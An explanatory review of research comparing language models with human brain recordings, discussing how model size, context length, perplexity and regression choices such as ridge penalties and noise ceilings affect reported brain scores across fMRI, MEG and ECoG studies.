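# Model Size, Context Length and the Similarity of Language Models to the Human Brain

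## How a language model is compared with a brain

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. When a person listens to a story and a language model processes the transcript, researchers can use the numbers inside the model to predict part of the person's brain activity, even though the model was not designed to resemble a brain. Neuroscientists have used this approach since the late 2010s, first with small networks and later with the large models behind modern chatbots.

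Some models predict brain activity better than others. Possible reasons include the model's size, the amount of preceding text it receives, and how well it predicts the next word. A larger model usually predicts text better and often accepts longer inputs, so separating the effects of these factors depends on details of the measurement. A fair number of disagreements in this field result from differences in how researchers set up their regressions.

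### Tokens, layers and parameters

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, so "there's" becomes "there" and "'s". The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design most current language models use, each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector (a step called attention) and then transforms the result with its own small network. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations. Each token has one vector of activations per layer, which reflects the preceding text as well as the token, so "bank" after "river" has different activations from "bank" after "savings".

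A model's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of activations per token in each layer. Its size is its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In a standard transformer, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so all the layers together have roughly 12 × depth × width². Doubling the depth therefore doubles the number of parameters in the layers, while doubling the width quadruples it. The embeddings, tables that hold a vector for each token in the vocabulary, add further parameters.

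*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, 6 to 80 layers, and widths from 768 to 8,192. Width matters because the regression uses the model's activations as predictors. A larger model usually has more of them, and that alone can change the score.

### Recording the brain

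Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in the flow of oxygenated blood to active neurons, measured in small cubes of tissue called voxels. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used voxels 2.6 mm on a side and took one image every two seconds. This resolution is high for a method that needs no surgery, but each voxel still holds roughly 2.6 billion synapses, based on Hong and colleagues' figure of 150 million per cubic millimetre of cortex.

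fMRI has poor time resolution. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026) describes how the blood signal takes 3 to 4 seconds to peak after a burst of neural activity and another 4 to 6 seconds to fall back. At two or three words a second, each image blends the responses to perhaps fifteen to thirty words.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields that electrical currents in the brain produce outside the head. It tracks activity by the millisecond, so researchers can examine what happens 100 or 400 milliseconds after a word begins. It locates activity only roughly, because many different arrangements of currents produce nearly the same field at the sensors. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) used MEG recordings of three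 people who listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and reduced the signal to 30 samples a second.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) measures brain activity precisely in both time and space, using electrodes that surgeons lay directly on the surface of the brain. Surgeons do this only for patients who need it, usually people with epilepsy whose doctors are trying to locate the source of their seizures. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*, released recordings from nine such patients with 1,330 electrodes between them. The electrode contacts are about 2 mm across, and the data have 512 samples a second. Researchers usually analyze power in the high-gamma band, between 70 and 200 Hz, which indicates how active the neurons near the electrode are. Doctors choose where to place the electrodes solely for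 clinical reasons, so coverage differs from patient to patient and leaves gaps. Recordings are also short. The podcast lasts 30 minutes and contains about 5,000 words, whereas the fMRI data of Antonello and colleagues cover roughly 20 hours of stories per person.

Researchers also choose which part of the brain to score. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) covers only the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly on the left, that respond selectively to language. Experimenters locate this network by comparing responses to sentences with responses to control material such as lists of non-words. Antonello and colleagues average over the whole cortex. Hong and colleagues use 160 of 1,339 electrodes, chosen because a simpler kind of word vector already predicted their activity. The raw averages from these studies are not directly comparable,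 because a whole-cortex average includes much tissue that has little to do with language.

### From a transcript to a brain score

The standard procedure begins by giving a person and a language model the same text. The person hears or reads it while their brain activity is recorded, and the model processes the transcript. For speech, the researchers also mark when each word starts.

Hong and colleagues then extract the model's activations for every word at every layer. When the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, they average the tokens' vectors, so each word has one vector per layer. The smallest GPT-Neo model has 12 layers and a width of 768, so each word of the story has 12 vectors of 768 numbers.

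Researchers then align these vectors with the recording. In fMRI the words come faster than the images, so Antonello and colleagues resample the activations to the times of the scans. Because the blood response is slow, they give the regression four copies of the activations, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression finds separate weights for each copy, so it can fit a response that rises and falls differently across the brain. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) explains this technique in detail. The copies quadruple the number of predictors, so a width of 768 becomes 3,072.

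With ECoG and MEG, researchers do not need this blending. They fit a separate regression at each time lag around the start of the word. Hong and colleagues use 161 lags, from two seconds before the word starts to two seconds after, in steps of 25 milliseconds.

The regression itself is nearly always ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \left\{ \lVert Y - XW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2 \right\}$$

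When the regression predicts brain activity, *X* has one row per word (or per scan) and one column per activation value. *Y* has the same rows and one column per voxel or electrode. *W* holds the weights. The first term is the squared error of the prediction, and the second is the penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a number λ.

With λ at zero, ridge regression is ordinary least squares, which does badly here because, with thousands of predictors and a noisy recording, it can fit the noise almost perfectly and then fail on new data. The penalty shrinks the weights by different amounts in different directions. Along a direction in which the activations have singular value *s* (roughly, how much they vary in that direction), ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight by *s*²/(*s*² + λ). This factor falls from nearly 1 for directions with a lot of variation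 to nearly 0 for those with very little. Researchers choose λ by trying many values on the training data. Raugel and colleagues search from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸.

Researchers test the fitted weights on data they left out of the fitting. Hong and colleagues cut the podcast into ten continuous stretches, fit the weights on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every stretch. Antonello and colleagues fit on about 95 stories and test on different ones. The distance between the training and test material affects the scores considerably, especially for an untrained model, which has the same design as the trained one but random weights.

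The brain score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the actual signal on held-out data. It equals 1 when the two signals rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. It ignores overall scale, so a prediction with the right shape but half the right amplitude scores the same as one with the full amplitude.

Each layer of a model gets its own score, so researchers must decide how to reduce these to one score for the model. Antonello and colleagues average each layer's score over the cortex and report the best layer's average. Hong and colleagues take the highest correlation over all layers and lags for each electrode, then average those maxima. Picking the maximum of many noisy scores biases the result upward, and an 80-layer model has more scores to pick from than a 6-layer one. This favours deeper models, which are mostly the larger ones, though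 the advantage is probably small because neighbouring layers have very similar scores.

### Noise ceilings

Brain recordings contain noise from the instrument, from the person's movements and from thoughts unrelated to the story. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest brain score possible given this noise. A score of 0.30 can be better than it looks if the ceiling is low.

One way to estimate it is repetition. Antonello and colleagues played one test story ten times to each person. Whatever recurs from one playing to the next is signal, and the rest is noise. Their ceiling, for an average over *N* playings, is

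$$CC_{max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{NP}{SP}}}$$

where *NP* is the power of the noise and *SP* the power of the signal. Take a voxel whose noise is ten times as strong as its signal. A single playing gives a ceiling of about 0.30, and the average of ten gives about 0.71. Nothing in the brain or the model has changed between those two figures, only the amount of averaging.

The other way uses other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues predict one person's brain activity from everyone else's, extrapolate to an infinitely large group, and treat the result as the ceiling for most of their datasets. They then divide:

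normalised brain score = raw brain score / noise ceiling

If a model has a raw score of 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.50, its normalised brain score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, or 60 per cent of the highest correlation the data allow. Explained variance is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the model accounts for only 36 per cent of the variance that could be explained.

A ceiling based on repetition captures everything stable in one person's response, including features specific to that brain, but one based on prediction from other people captures only what listeners share. A regression fitted to an individual could therefore in principle exceed the second kind. Dividing by a tiny, uncertain ceiling can produce absurd scores, so Antonello and colleagues raise any ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25. The choice of ceiling hardly matters when comparing models on the same voxels, because every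 model's score is divided by the same numbers. It matters when researchers average over datasets or claim that models have explained nearly everything that can be explained.

### The direction of prediction, and an alternative to regression

Most researchers predict brain activity from the model's activations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025, and 22 of them work in this direction. A high score then means that the activations contain information that accounts for the brain signal, but much of what they contain may be unrelated to it. A very wide model might score well with only a small brain-like part, because the regression would put its weight on that part.

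Raugel and colleagues reverse the usual direction and predict the model from the brain. In their regression, *X* is the MEG signal at one moment and *Y* is the activations of one layer, so the score reflects how much of the layer a linear map can recover from the brain. The number of predictors is the number of MEG sensors, which does not depend on the size of the model. The number of targets would still vary, so they reduce each layer to 50 components with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They also compare the depth of a layer with the time at which it best matches the brain, a measure they call the temporal score. Brain scores from both directions are correlations on held-out data, but their sizes are not comparable, and a finding in one direction need not hold in the other.

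The main alternative to regression is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't fit any weights. The researcher computes the distance between each pair of sentences in a set, first in the model's activations and then in the brain recording, and correlates the two lists of distances. The score is high if sentences that are close together in the model are also close together in the brain. A related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also compares the two sets of similarities without fitting weights.

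Unlike linear regression, CKA and RSA have no fitted weights to overfit, but they did worse in a test by AlKhamissi and colleagues. The researchers gave Pythia models random strings of tokens in place of the sentences that people had read or heard, which should sharply lower the score on a sound measure. CKA gave about the same score for random strings as for real text, and even rated untrained models above trained ones. RSA did better, and linear regression separated random strings from real text most clearly. This is a good reason for the field's preference for linear regression, at least on the language datasets available so far.

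### Three things called context

The word "context" covers three quantities that are easy to confuse.

The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take in. Among the models Hong and colleagues used, it is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2, 2,048 for GPT-Neo and OPT, and 4,096 for Llama 2.

In these experiments, context length is the amount of preceding text the researcher supplies when reading out the activations for a word, which can be far less than the model's context window allows. Raugel and colleagues supply 50 words by default and up to 1,000 when they study the effect of context. Antonello and colleagues let the input grow to 512 tokens, cut it back to the most recent 256, and let it grow again. This saves a great deal of computing and gives most words between 256 and 512 tokens of preceding text. Hong and colleagues fill each model's context window, so their Llama 2 models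 receive up to four times as much of the podcast as their GPT-2 models, and a comparison between the two families changes context length as well as size.

The context that affects a model's activations may be shorter than the input. A model given 2,000 tokens may produce almost the same activations for a word as it would with only the last 50. A researcher can't tell this from the context window or the input length, and has to remove, replace or shuffle the distant words and check whether this changes the activations or the brain score.

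A person listening to a story in the scanner also has a context, but it does not reset after 512 tokens. By the twentieth minute, the listener has heard all of the story so far and remembers an unknown part of it. A longer input makes the model's situation more like the listener's in principle, but experiments have to test whether it also makes the model's activations more similar to brain activity.

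### Measuring how well a model predicts

At each position in a text a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surprisal of the token that follows is the negative logarithm of the probability it had:

$$s(w_t) = -\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is zero for a token with probability 1 and rises as the probability falls. Perplexity summarises how well a model predicts a whole text, and lower is better. It is calculated by averaging the surprisal per token and then reversing the logarithm. A model that gives each true token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, which is the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

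Next-token accuracy, a cruder measure than perplexity, is the share of positions at which the model gave the true token the highest probability. Top-*k* accuracy is the share at which the true token was among the *k* most probable. Suppose one model gives every true token a probability of 0.9, and another gives it 0.4 and every other token less. Both have an accuracy of 100 per cent, but their perplexities are about 1.1 and 2.5. A study that uses only one of these measures to test prediction may therefore miss a relation that the other would show.

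Perplexity depends on the text used to compute it. Hong and colleagues use the podcast transcript, the same words the patients heard. AlKhamissi and colleagues use a thousand web documents, so their perplexity reflects how well a model predicts English prose in general more than how well it predicts the sentences in the experiment. Perplexity per token also depends on the tokenizer, because cutting words into smaller pieces creates more tokens, many of them easy to predict. Comparisons are therefore safer within a family of models that shares a tokenizer.

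### Why researchers use model families

The simplest way to test the effect of size is to plot the brain scores of released models against their parameter counts. But released models also differ in many other ways, including how much text they were trained on. Antonello and colleagues give the training text as 1.4 trillion tokens for the LLaMA models they used and 180 billion for OPT. If a LLaMA model has a higher brain score than an OPT model of the same size or smaller, the extra training text is as plausible an explanation as any other.

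When all the models in a family are trained on the same text, differences in training text cannot explain differences in their results. Hong and colleagues use four models from one such family, GPT-Neo, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 20 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of English documents. They still differ in more than size, because the 20-billion model has a different tokenizer from the other three.

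Pythia is a more strictly controlled family of models, built by the research group EleutherAI for experiments of this kind (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). The original suite has eight sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens of text, in the same order and in sequences of 2,048 tokens. All sizes share one tokenizer and one batch size. The developers saved 154 snapshots of each model during training, so researchers can also track how its brain score changes as it learns.

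| Model | Layers (depth) | Width | Parameters outside the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 18.9 million |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 85.1 million |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 806 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.21 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 2.52 billion |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.44 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 11.3 billion |

Model size in this table still combines width and depth, which do not always increase together. Width never falls from one row to the next, but depth drops from 24 layers in the 410M model to 16 in the 1.0B model, so added depth cannot explain a rise in brain score between those two. Comparing the 2.8B and 6.9B models comes close to isolating width, because they have the same depth. Comparing the 1.0B and 1.4B models, which have the same width, comes close to isolating depth. The learning rate, which sets how large each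 adjustment in training is, also drops as the models grow, from 0.001 at 70M to 0.00012 at 12B.

EleutherAI later added two smaller models. Both have 6 layers, with a width of 128 for the 14M model and 256 for the 31M model, according to the card for *Pythia-14M-deduped*. Their names can be misleading, since only 1.2 million of the 14M model's 14.1 million parameters lie outside the embeddings. From the 14M model to the 12B model, total parameters grow about 840-fold and parameters outside the embeddings about 9,500-fold. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size by the count without embeddings. The choice of count can change whether a curve plotted against model size looks straight or bent.

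It is also somewhat unclear which data the smallest Pythia model was trained on. EleutherAI's model card says the 14M model exists only in a version trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, list a 14M model in a suite of ten that they describe as trained on the same data, and they trained nine more 14M models on the standard Pile. Readers who infer a trend from the smallest Pythia model's result should check which version the study used.

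Training every model on the same amount of text could make the effect of size look bigger than it is. Three hundred billion tokens come to more than 4,000 per parameter for the 70M model but about 25 per parameter for the 12B. Van der Wal and colleagues studied the five sizes up to 410M and found that all except the 410M lost accuracy on language tasks later in training, with the smallest losing the most. In a comparison of finished models, the large ones therefore still perform well, while the small ones are somewhat worse than they were earlier in training.

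Chance in training seems to be a lesser concern. A model's random starting weights and the make-up of its training batches depend on a number called the seed, and the original suite has one run per size. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more seeds for each of those five sizes. Two of the fifty runs were outliers in accuracy, both at 410M and both with sudden spikes in training loss. Models above 410M have only one run per size, so it is unknown how much the brain score of the 6.9B or 12B model would change with a different seed.

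## Comparisons of released models of different sizes

Until 2023, comparisons of released models covered a narrow range of sizes. Most researchers used GPT-2 or a similar model, and the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters.

### OPT and LLaMA in three listeners

Antonello and colleagues extended the range to 175 billion parameters. They scored six of Meta's OPT models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and two of its LLaMA models, with 33 and 66 billion. They fitted the regression to roughly 33,000 brain images from each of the three listeners.

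The brain score rose by about 15 per cent from OPT-125M to OPT-30B, which would take a score of 0.100 to 0.115. OPT-30B has 240 times as many parameters, or about 2.4 factors of ten, so the gain averages about 6 per cent for each tenfold increase in size. The researchers' fitted line has a lower slope, 4.4 per cent per tenfold increase, because it includes all six OPT models, and the two largest did no better than OPT-30B.

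More brain-scan data improved scores far more than larger models did. Fitting OPT-125M on ten times as many stories raised its score by 122 per cent.

They attribute the plateau above 30 billion parameters to the regression. Because of the four delayed copies, the number of predictors is four times the model's width:

| Model | Width | Predictors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 768 | 3,072 | 35.91 |
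| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 8,192 | 22.48 |
| OPT-13B | 5,120 | 20,480 | 18.17 |
| OPT-30B | 7,168 | 28,672 | 17.35 |
| OPT-66B | 9,216 | 36,864 | 16.56 |
| OPT-175B | 12,288 | 49,152 | not given |
| LLaMA-33B | 6,656 | 26,624 | 10.21 |
| LLaMA-66B | 8,192 | 32,768 | 9.73 |

The regression has fewer predictors than images (33,000) for OPT-30B but more for OPT-66B, where many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. The smaller of the two LLaMA models also scored higher, and LLaMA-66B has almost exactly one predictor per image.

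The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation, but another result in the same paper makes it less convincing. Antonello and colleagues also fitted OPT-125M and OPT-30B on a single story, which yields only a few hundred images. OPT-30B had dozens of predictors for every image, yet it scored higher than OPT-125M in all three listeners. Having far more predictors than images therefore does not cancel the advantage of a much better model. It could still hide a small advantage, and OPT-66B's perplexity is only slightly better than OPT-30B's.

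The best LLaMA model scored about 5 per cent higher than the best OPT model, although the two are nearly the same size. Within OPT, a gain of that size takes roughly a tenfold increase in parameters. Antonello and colleagues suspect that LLaMA did better because it was trained on much more text.

They also found that long inputs can raise brain scores for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. Near the start of a story, a model has little preceding text, and its activations reflect how much it has. In some voxels the fMRI signal drifts during the first minute of a scan, so the regression can predict the drift from the amount of text. This inflated scores by up to 20 per cent, mostly in early auditory cortex. The researchers removed the effect by excluding the first 100 seconds of every test story from the scoring.

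### Electrodes, a podcast and models up to 70 billion parameters

Hong and colleagues studied the same question using electrodes on the surface of the brain. Ten patients listened to the podcast, and the analysis used 160 left-hemisphere electrodes from eight of them. The models came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2 families and ranged from 82 million to 70 billion parameters.

Brain scores again rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, then levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. OPT-66B scored lower than smaller OPT models. Scores still rose with size when the researchers reduced every model's activations to the same 50 components, a kind of control discussed in the next section.

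Perplexity on the podcast kept improving with model size after the brain scores had stopped improving. Hong and colleagues suggest that the largest models learn rare features of language, and that the podcast's 5,000 words contain too few examples of these to affect the score. Scores rose when the regression was fitted on more of the podcast, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would need a much longer recording from the same patients.

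Hong and colleagues filled each model's context window with text. If more text raises brain scores, some of the apparent effect of size across model families comes from differences in context length. Context length can't easily explain the plateau, though, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was among those given the most text.

The comparison within GPT-Neo avoids this problem because its four models received equally long inputs and were trained on the same text. Hong and colleagues compared each of the three larger models with the 125-million-parameter model, electrode by electrode. Each larger model scored significantly higher at about a third of the 160 electrodes, after a strict correction for the number of tests. Averaged over electrodes, the 20-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 125-million-parameter model at most of the time lags between two seconds before a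 word began and 575 milliseconds after.

The gain differed by region. Scores rose with each step in size in the middle and anterior parts of the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the upper side of the temporal lobe that is important for hearing speech, and in Brodmann area 44, the rear part of Broca's area in the frontal lobe. In the neighbouring area 45 and in the temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe, scores stopped rising after the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The largest model scored significantly higher than the smallest in every region except the temporal pole, which had only six electrodes, too few to conclude much from the result.

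### The best layer moves towards the input

The layer that best predicts brain activity also depends on model size. Hong and colleagues found that prediction peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers of the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. In the 20-billion-parameter model, the best layer for most electrodes was in the first quarter. The best layer also moved earlier with size in the other model families, but at different rates.

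The shift looks smaller when measured in number of layers. Three quarters of the way through a 12-layer model is layer 9, and the first quarter of the 44-layer model ends at layer 11. Hong and colleagues conclude that a large model takes about as many layers as a small one to build the features that match the brain, and that its remaining layers specialise in predicting the next token.

Size is probably not the only thing that affects how deep a model's best layer is. In the fMRI data of Antonello and colleagues, the best layer of OPT-30B was the 33rd of 48, more than two thirds of the way through. For LLaMA-33B, which has nearly the same number of parameters, they used the 18th of 60. Some other difference between the two families, perhaps in the amount of training text, must explain this.

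In the small GPT-Neo model, temporal electrodes matched earlier layers and frontal electrodes matched later ones, consistent with the usual view that language is processed in stages. This order nearly disappeared in the 20-billion-parameter model, because most electrodes matched its early layers. It reappeared when the researchers considered only the first half of the layers. The best-matching layer was then, on average, 22 per cent of the way through the model for the middle superior temporal gyrus and 37 per cent for area 44, although electrodes within each region varied a lot.

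The timing of the best match did not change with model size. With the small model, the score peaked 25 milliseconds before word onset in the middle superior temporal gyrus, 225 milliseconds after onset in the anterior part, and around 350 milliseconds after onset in the frontal areas and the temporal pole. With the large model, the score peaked in a similar sequence.

### Attention weights and fifty readers

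Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling, but not instruction tuning, increases large language models’ alignment*, used attention weights as predictors instead of activations. When a transformer processes a word, each of its attention heads assigns a weight to every earlier word, which determines how much the earlier word contributes. Each row of their regression is a pair of words from the same sentence, and each column is one attention head. The regression has 7,388 rows but far fewer columns than a regression on activations, since a layer has only dozens of heads.

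The brain data came from 50 native English speakers who read five science articles in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers also used the eye movements to arrange the fMRI signal by pairs of words. They analyzed a cluster of left frontal and temporal cortex where this signal varied with the readers' glances back to earlier words.

Before fitting, they removed what they call trivial patterns from the attention weights, such as the habit of many heads of attending to the first word of a sentence or to the word just before. The published article, *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (2025), has a supplement with normalised brain scores both with and without this step:

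| Model | Prediction loss | Score, patterns removed | Score, raw attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | not given | 0.384 | 0.639 |
| GPT-2 355M | not given | 0.434 | 0.591 |
| GPT-2 774M | 5.268 | 0.458 | 0.630 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | not given | 0.452 | 0.616 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4.876 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| LLaMA 13B | 4.873 | 0.583 | 0.671 |
| LLaMA 30B | 4.801 | 0.586 | 0.665 |
| LLaMA 65B | 4.805 | 0.624 | 0.700 |

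With the patterns removed, the brain score rises by 25 per cent from LLaMA 7B to LLaMA 65B, with no sign of a plateau. The prediction loss (the average surprisal on the articles) falls by only 1.5 per cent between the same models. The brain score rises most from 7B to 13B, where the loss barely changes. Sentences of about ten words probably give even a large model little context, so this text may be a poor test of how much better the large models predict.

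The size effect depends heavily on the removal step. With raw attention weights, the gain from 7B to 65B shrinks from 25 to 5 per cent, and the gain from the smallest GPT-2 to LLaMA 65B shrinks from 62 to about 10 per cent. Every model also scores higher with raw weights. The removed patterns must therefore help to predict the fMRI signal, and small models seem to capture them about as well as large ones. Gao and colleagues justify the removal by saying that readers' eye movements show no such patterns, but this is a weaker reason for removing them when predicting fMRI signals than when predicting eye movements.

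In the eye-movement data, most of the apparent effect of size comes from a gap between the GPT-2 and LLaMA families, which also differ in design and training text. The four GPT-2 models scored between 0.174 and 0.186 at predicting backward glances, and their scores did not follow the order of their sizes. LLaMA 7B scored 0.346, and scores rose to 0.406 among the larger LLaMA models.

A second dataset in the supplement covers 26 Mandarin speakers who listened to 20 minutes of *The Little Prince*. On this dataset, Llama 3 scored 0.158 with 8 billion parameters and 0.199 with 70 billion. Instruction tuning, which trains a finished model further to follow requests, made no difference to the models' scores on the data from readers. On the data from listeners, the tuned 70-billion model scored 0.174, so its gain over the 8-billion model was less than half that of the untuned 70-billion model.

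### The left hemisphere

fMRI recordings of people listening to the whole of *The Little Prince* have become a standard test for these comparisons. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, averaged the recordings of 49 English speakers and scored 28 models on how well they predicted the average. The models came from eight families and ranged from 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters. In the quarter of voxels that responded most consistently across listeners, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was 0.95. This correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, but not how high they are or how steeply they rise with size.

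The study was designed to explain why brain maps made with language models had been nearly symmetrical, even though damage to the left hemisphere causes most language disorders. The map from the smallest model tested, a GPT-2, was also nearly symmetrical. Larger models had higher scores in both hemispheres, but scores rose faster with size in the left. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and the left-right difference in scores was 0.89.

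The left-right asymmetry still grew with model size after Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier divided each voxel's score by a measure of how consistent its signal was across listeners, so cleaner recordings from the left hemisphere probably don't explain it. In untrained models, the left-right difference stayed flat as size increased. The same activations predict both hemispheres, so a larger number of predictors alone would not obviously favour the left. These results are some of the better evidence that larger trained models contain more of something specific to language.

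The pattern held in smaller tests with Chinese and French listeners, but only three of five people analyzed separately showed a significant increase in asymmetry over the whole brain. Size mattered most in the left angular gyrus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, which help people follow the meaning of a story and also respond to much besides language.

The correlation between log size and brain score was weaker among the ten models with more than 3 billion parameters (0.30) and not significant (p = 0.41). With only ten models, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.8, so this result can't establish that the trend stops. Performance on language benchmarks still correlated strongly with brain score in this group.

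*Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) scored 14 models, almost all in that upper range, on the recordings of Mandarin speakers who had heard the same book, with one fMRI response per sentence. The large models all have between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters, so size hardly varies among them. BERT, the only much smaller model, scored lower, but it also has an older design, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. The study is therefore weak evidence that larger models align better with the brain, although López-Cardona and colleagues cite it for that claim.

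Lei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 (p = 0.030) between brain score and performance on a task they designed. For each Chinese sentence, they wrote five English versions, one correct and four altered, and checked whether the model's vector for the correct one was closest to its vector for the Chinese. The best model succeeded 31.4 per cent of the time and the worst 6.4 per cent, while guessing would give 20 per cent. The test is a doubtful measure of comprehension because several models did worse than chance. The correlation does show that brain scores can vary among models of nearly equal size, and that something other than parameter count must be responsible.

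### Results from 2026 that suggest saturation

Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, argue that about 3 billion parameters are enough. They used fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories and gave every model at most 20 preceding words, so context length did not vary with size. For the Qwen2.5 family they report these differences in normalised brain score:

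| Comparison | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| 3B minus 1.5B | 0.073 | 0.004 |
| 7B minus 1.5B | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 14B minus 1.5B | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| 3B minus 7B | 0.028 | 0.06 |
| 14B minus 7B | 0.028 | 0.10 |
| 3B minus 14B | 0.000 | 1.00 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model is clearly worse than the rest, and the 3-billion and 14-billion models are level. The 7-billion model scores below those two but above the smallest, which doesn't fit a simple relationship between size and score. The paper's text describes the 7-billion model's deficit as significant, which conflicts with the figures above. Oota and colleagues report the same overall pattern for Llama and DeepSeek models, and for Qwen2.5 when the same people read the stories. They also tried to reconstruct the stories from brain activity, but their text and table assign the scores to different models, so the encoding results are more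 reliable.

Nine people are enough to detect the drop at 1.5 billion parameters, but perhaps not a continued slow rise. On the slope that Antonello and colleagues fitted, going from 3 to 14 billion parameters should raise the score by about 3 per cent, which is a little under 0.03 given the 3-billion model's normalised score of 0.924. Judging by the other comparisons in the table, the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 0.03 to 0.05, so a gain of this size could easily go unnoticed.

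A score of 0.924 also leaves little room for improvement. Models with 3 billion or more parameters may all be close to the noise ceiling, in which case the plateau would reflect the limits of what these recordings can measure more than the properties of the models.

Oota and colleagues also shrank models after training. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning sets the smallest parameters to zero. Two of three quantisation methods barely changed the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score (0.930 and 0.933), and the third lowered it to 0.910. Pruning half of the weights in the model's linear layers lowered the score only to 0.907.

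The pruned 3-billion model has about as many working parameters as the 1.5-billion model but keeps its original width and depth. It scores 0.017 below the full 3-billion model, while the 1.5-billion model scores 0.073 below it, so parameter count alone evidently does not determine the score. However, pruning differs from training a small model from scratch, because the large model has already learned with all its parameters and loses only the least important ones. The 1.5-billion model had fewer dispensable weights, and its score dropped markedly when the researchers removed half of its weights.

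In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 1 per cent of parameters that mattered most across English, Chinese and French, and the brain score over the whole brain fell by 60 per cent.

Their finding on size is a by-product. They compared two sizes in each of three model families (Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), using the *Little Prince* recordings of 112 English, Chinese and French speakers, and saw no systematic gain from about 7 billion to 13 or 14 billion parameters. They report no statistical test of this. The slope from OPT implies a gain of only about 1.3 per cent for a doubling of size, so a clear difference would have been surprising. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used the same recordings of the 49 English speakers and found no significant trend among models above 3 billion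 parameters.

Cui and colleagues took activations only from each model's final layer, with up to 512 tokens of text. Using only the final layer may put larger models at a disadvantage. If the best layer moves towards the input as models grow, the final layer of a larger model is further from its best layer, and its score understates the score the model could reach.

### Why the curves flatten at different sizes

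Antonello and colleagues reported a plateau at about 30 billion parameters with about 33,000 images per person, Hong and colleagues at about 7 billion with about 5,000 words, and Oota and colleagues at about 3 billion with 3,737 images. These plateaus follow the amount of data more closely than they follow a single model size. They should fall at roughly the same size if brains resembled models only up to some fixed level of complexity. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, whose trend faded above 3 billion parameters, had roughly 2,500 images, though averaging over 49 people made each image much less noisy.

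The four studies used different recordings and models, so they can only suggest such a pattern. Antonello and colleagues offer some direct support, since additional stories helped OPT-30B more than OPT-125M. The results of Gao and colleagues might also fit, because their regression had few predictors and their scores kept rising up to 65 billion parameters, though only with the trivial patterns removed. A decisive experiment would score a model family on growing portions of one very long recording and check whether the plateau moves to larger models.

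The rise at small sizes is better supported. Models with a few billion parameters score higher than models with a few hundred million in fMRI and electrode recordings, in readers and listeners, and in more than one language. The cause is harder to establish because released models differ in many ways besides size. The 28 models tested by Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier aren't independent, since members of a family share a design and usually a training text, and the newer families tend to have both larger members and better training. Even a very small p-value for the trend can't separate the effect of size from these other differences. The trend does hold within several of the families, including GPT-2, OPT and Qwen1.5, which is better evidence for an effect of size than the overall correlation.

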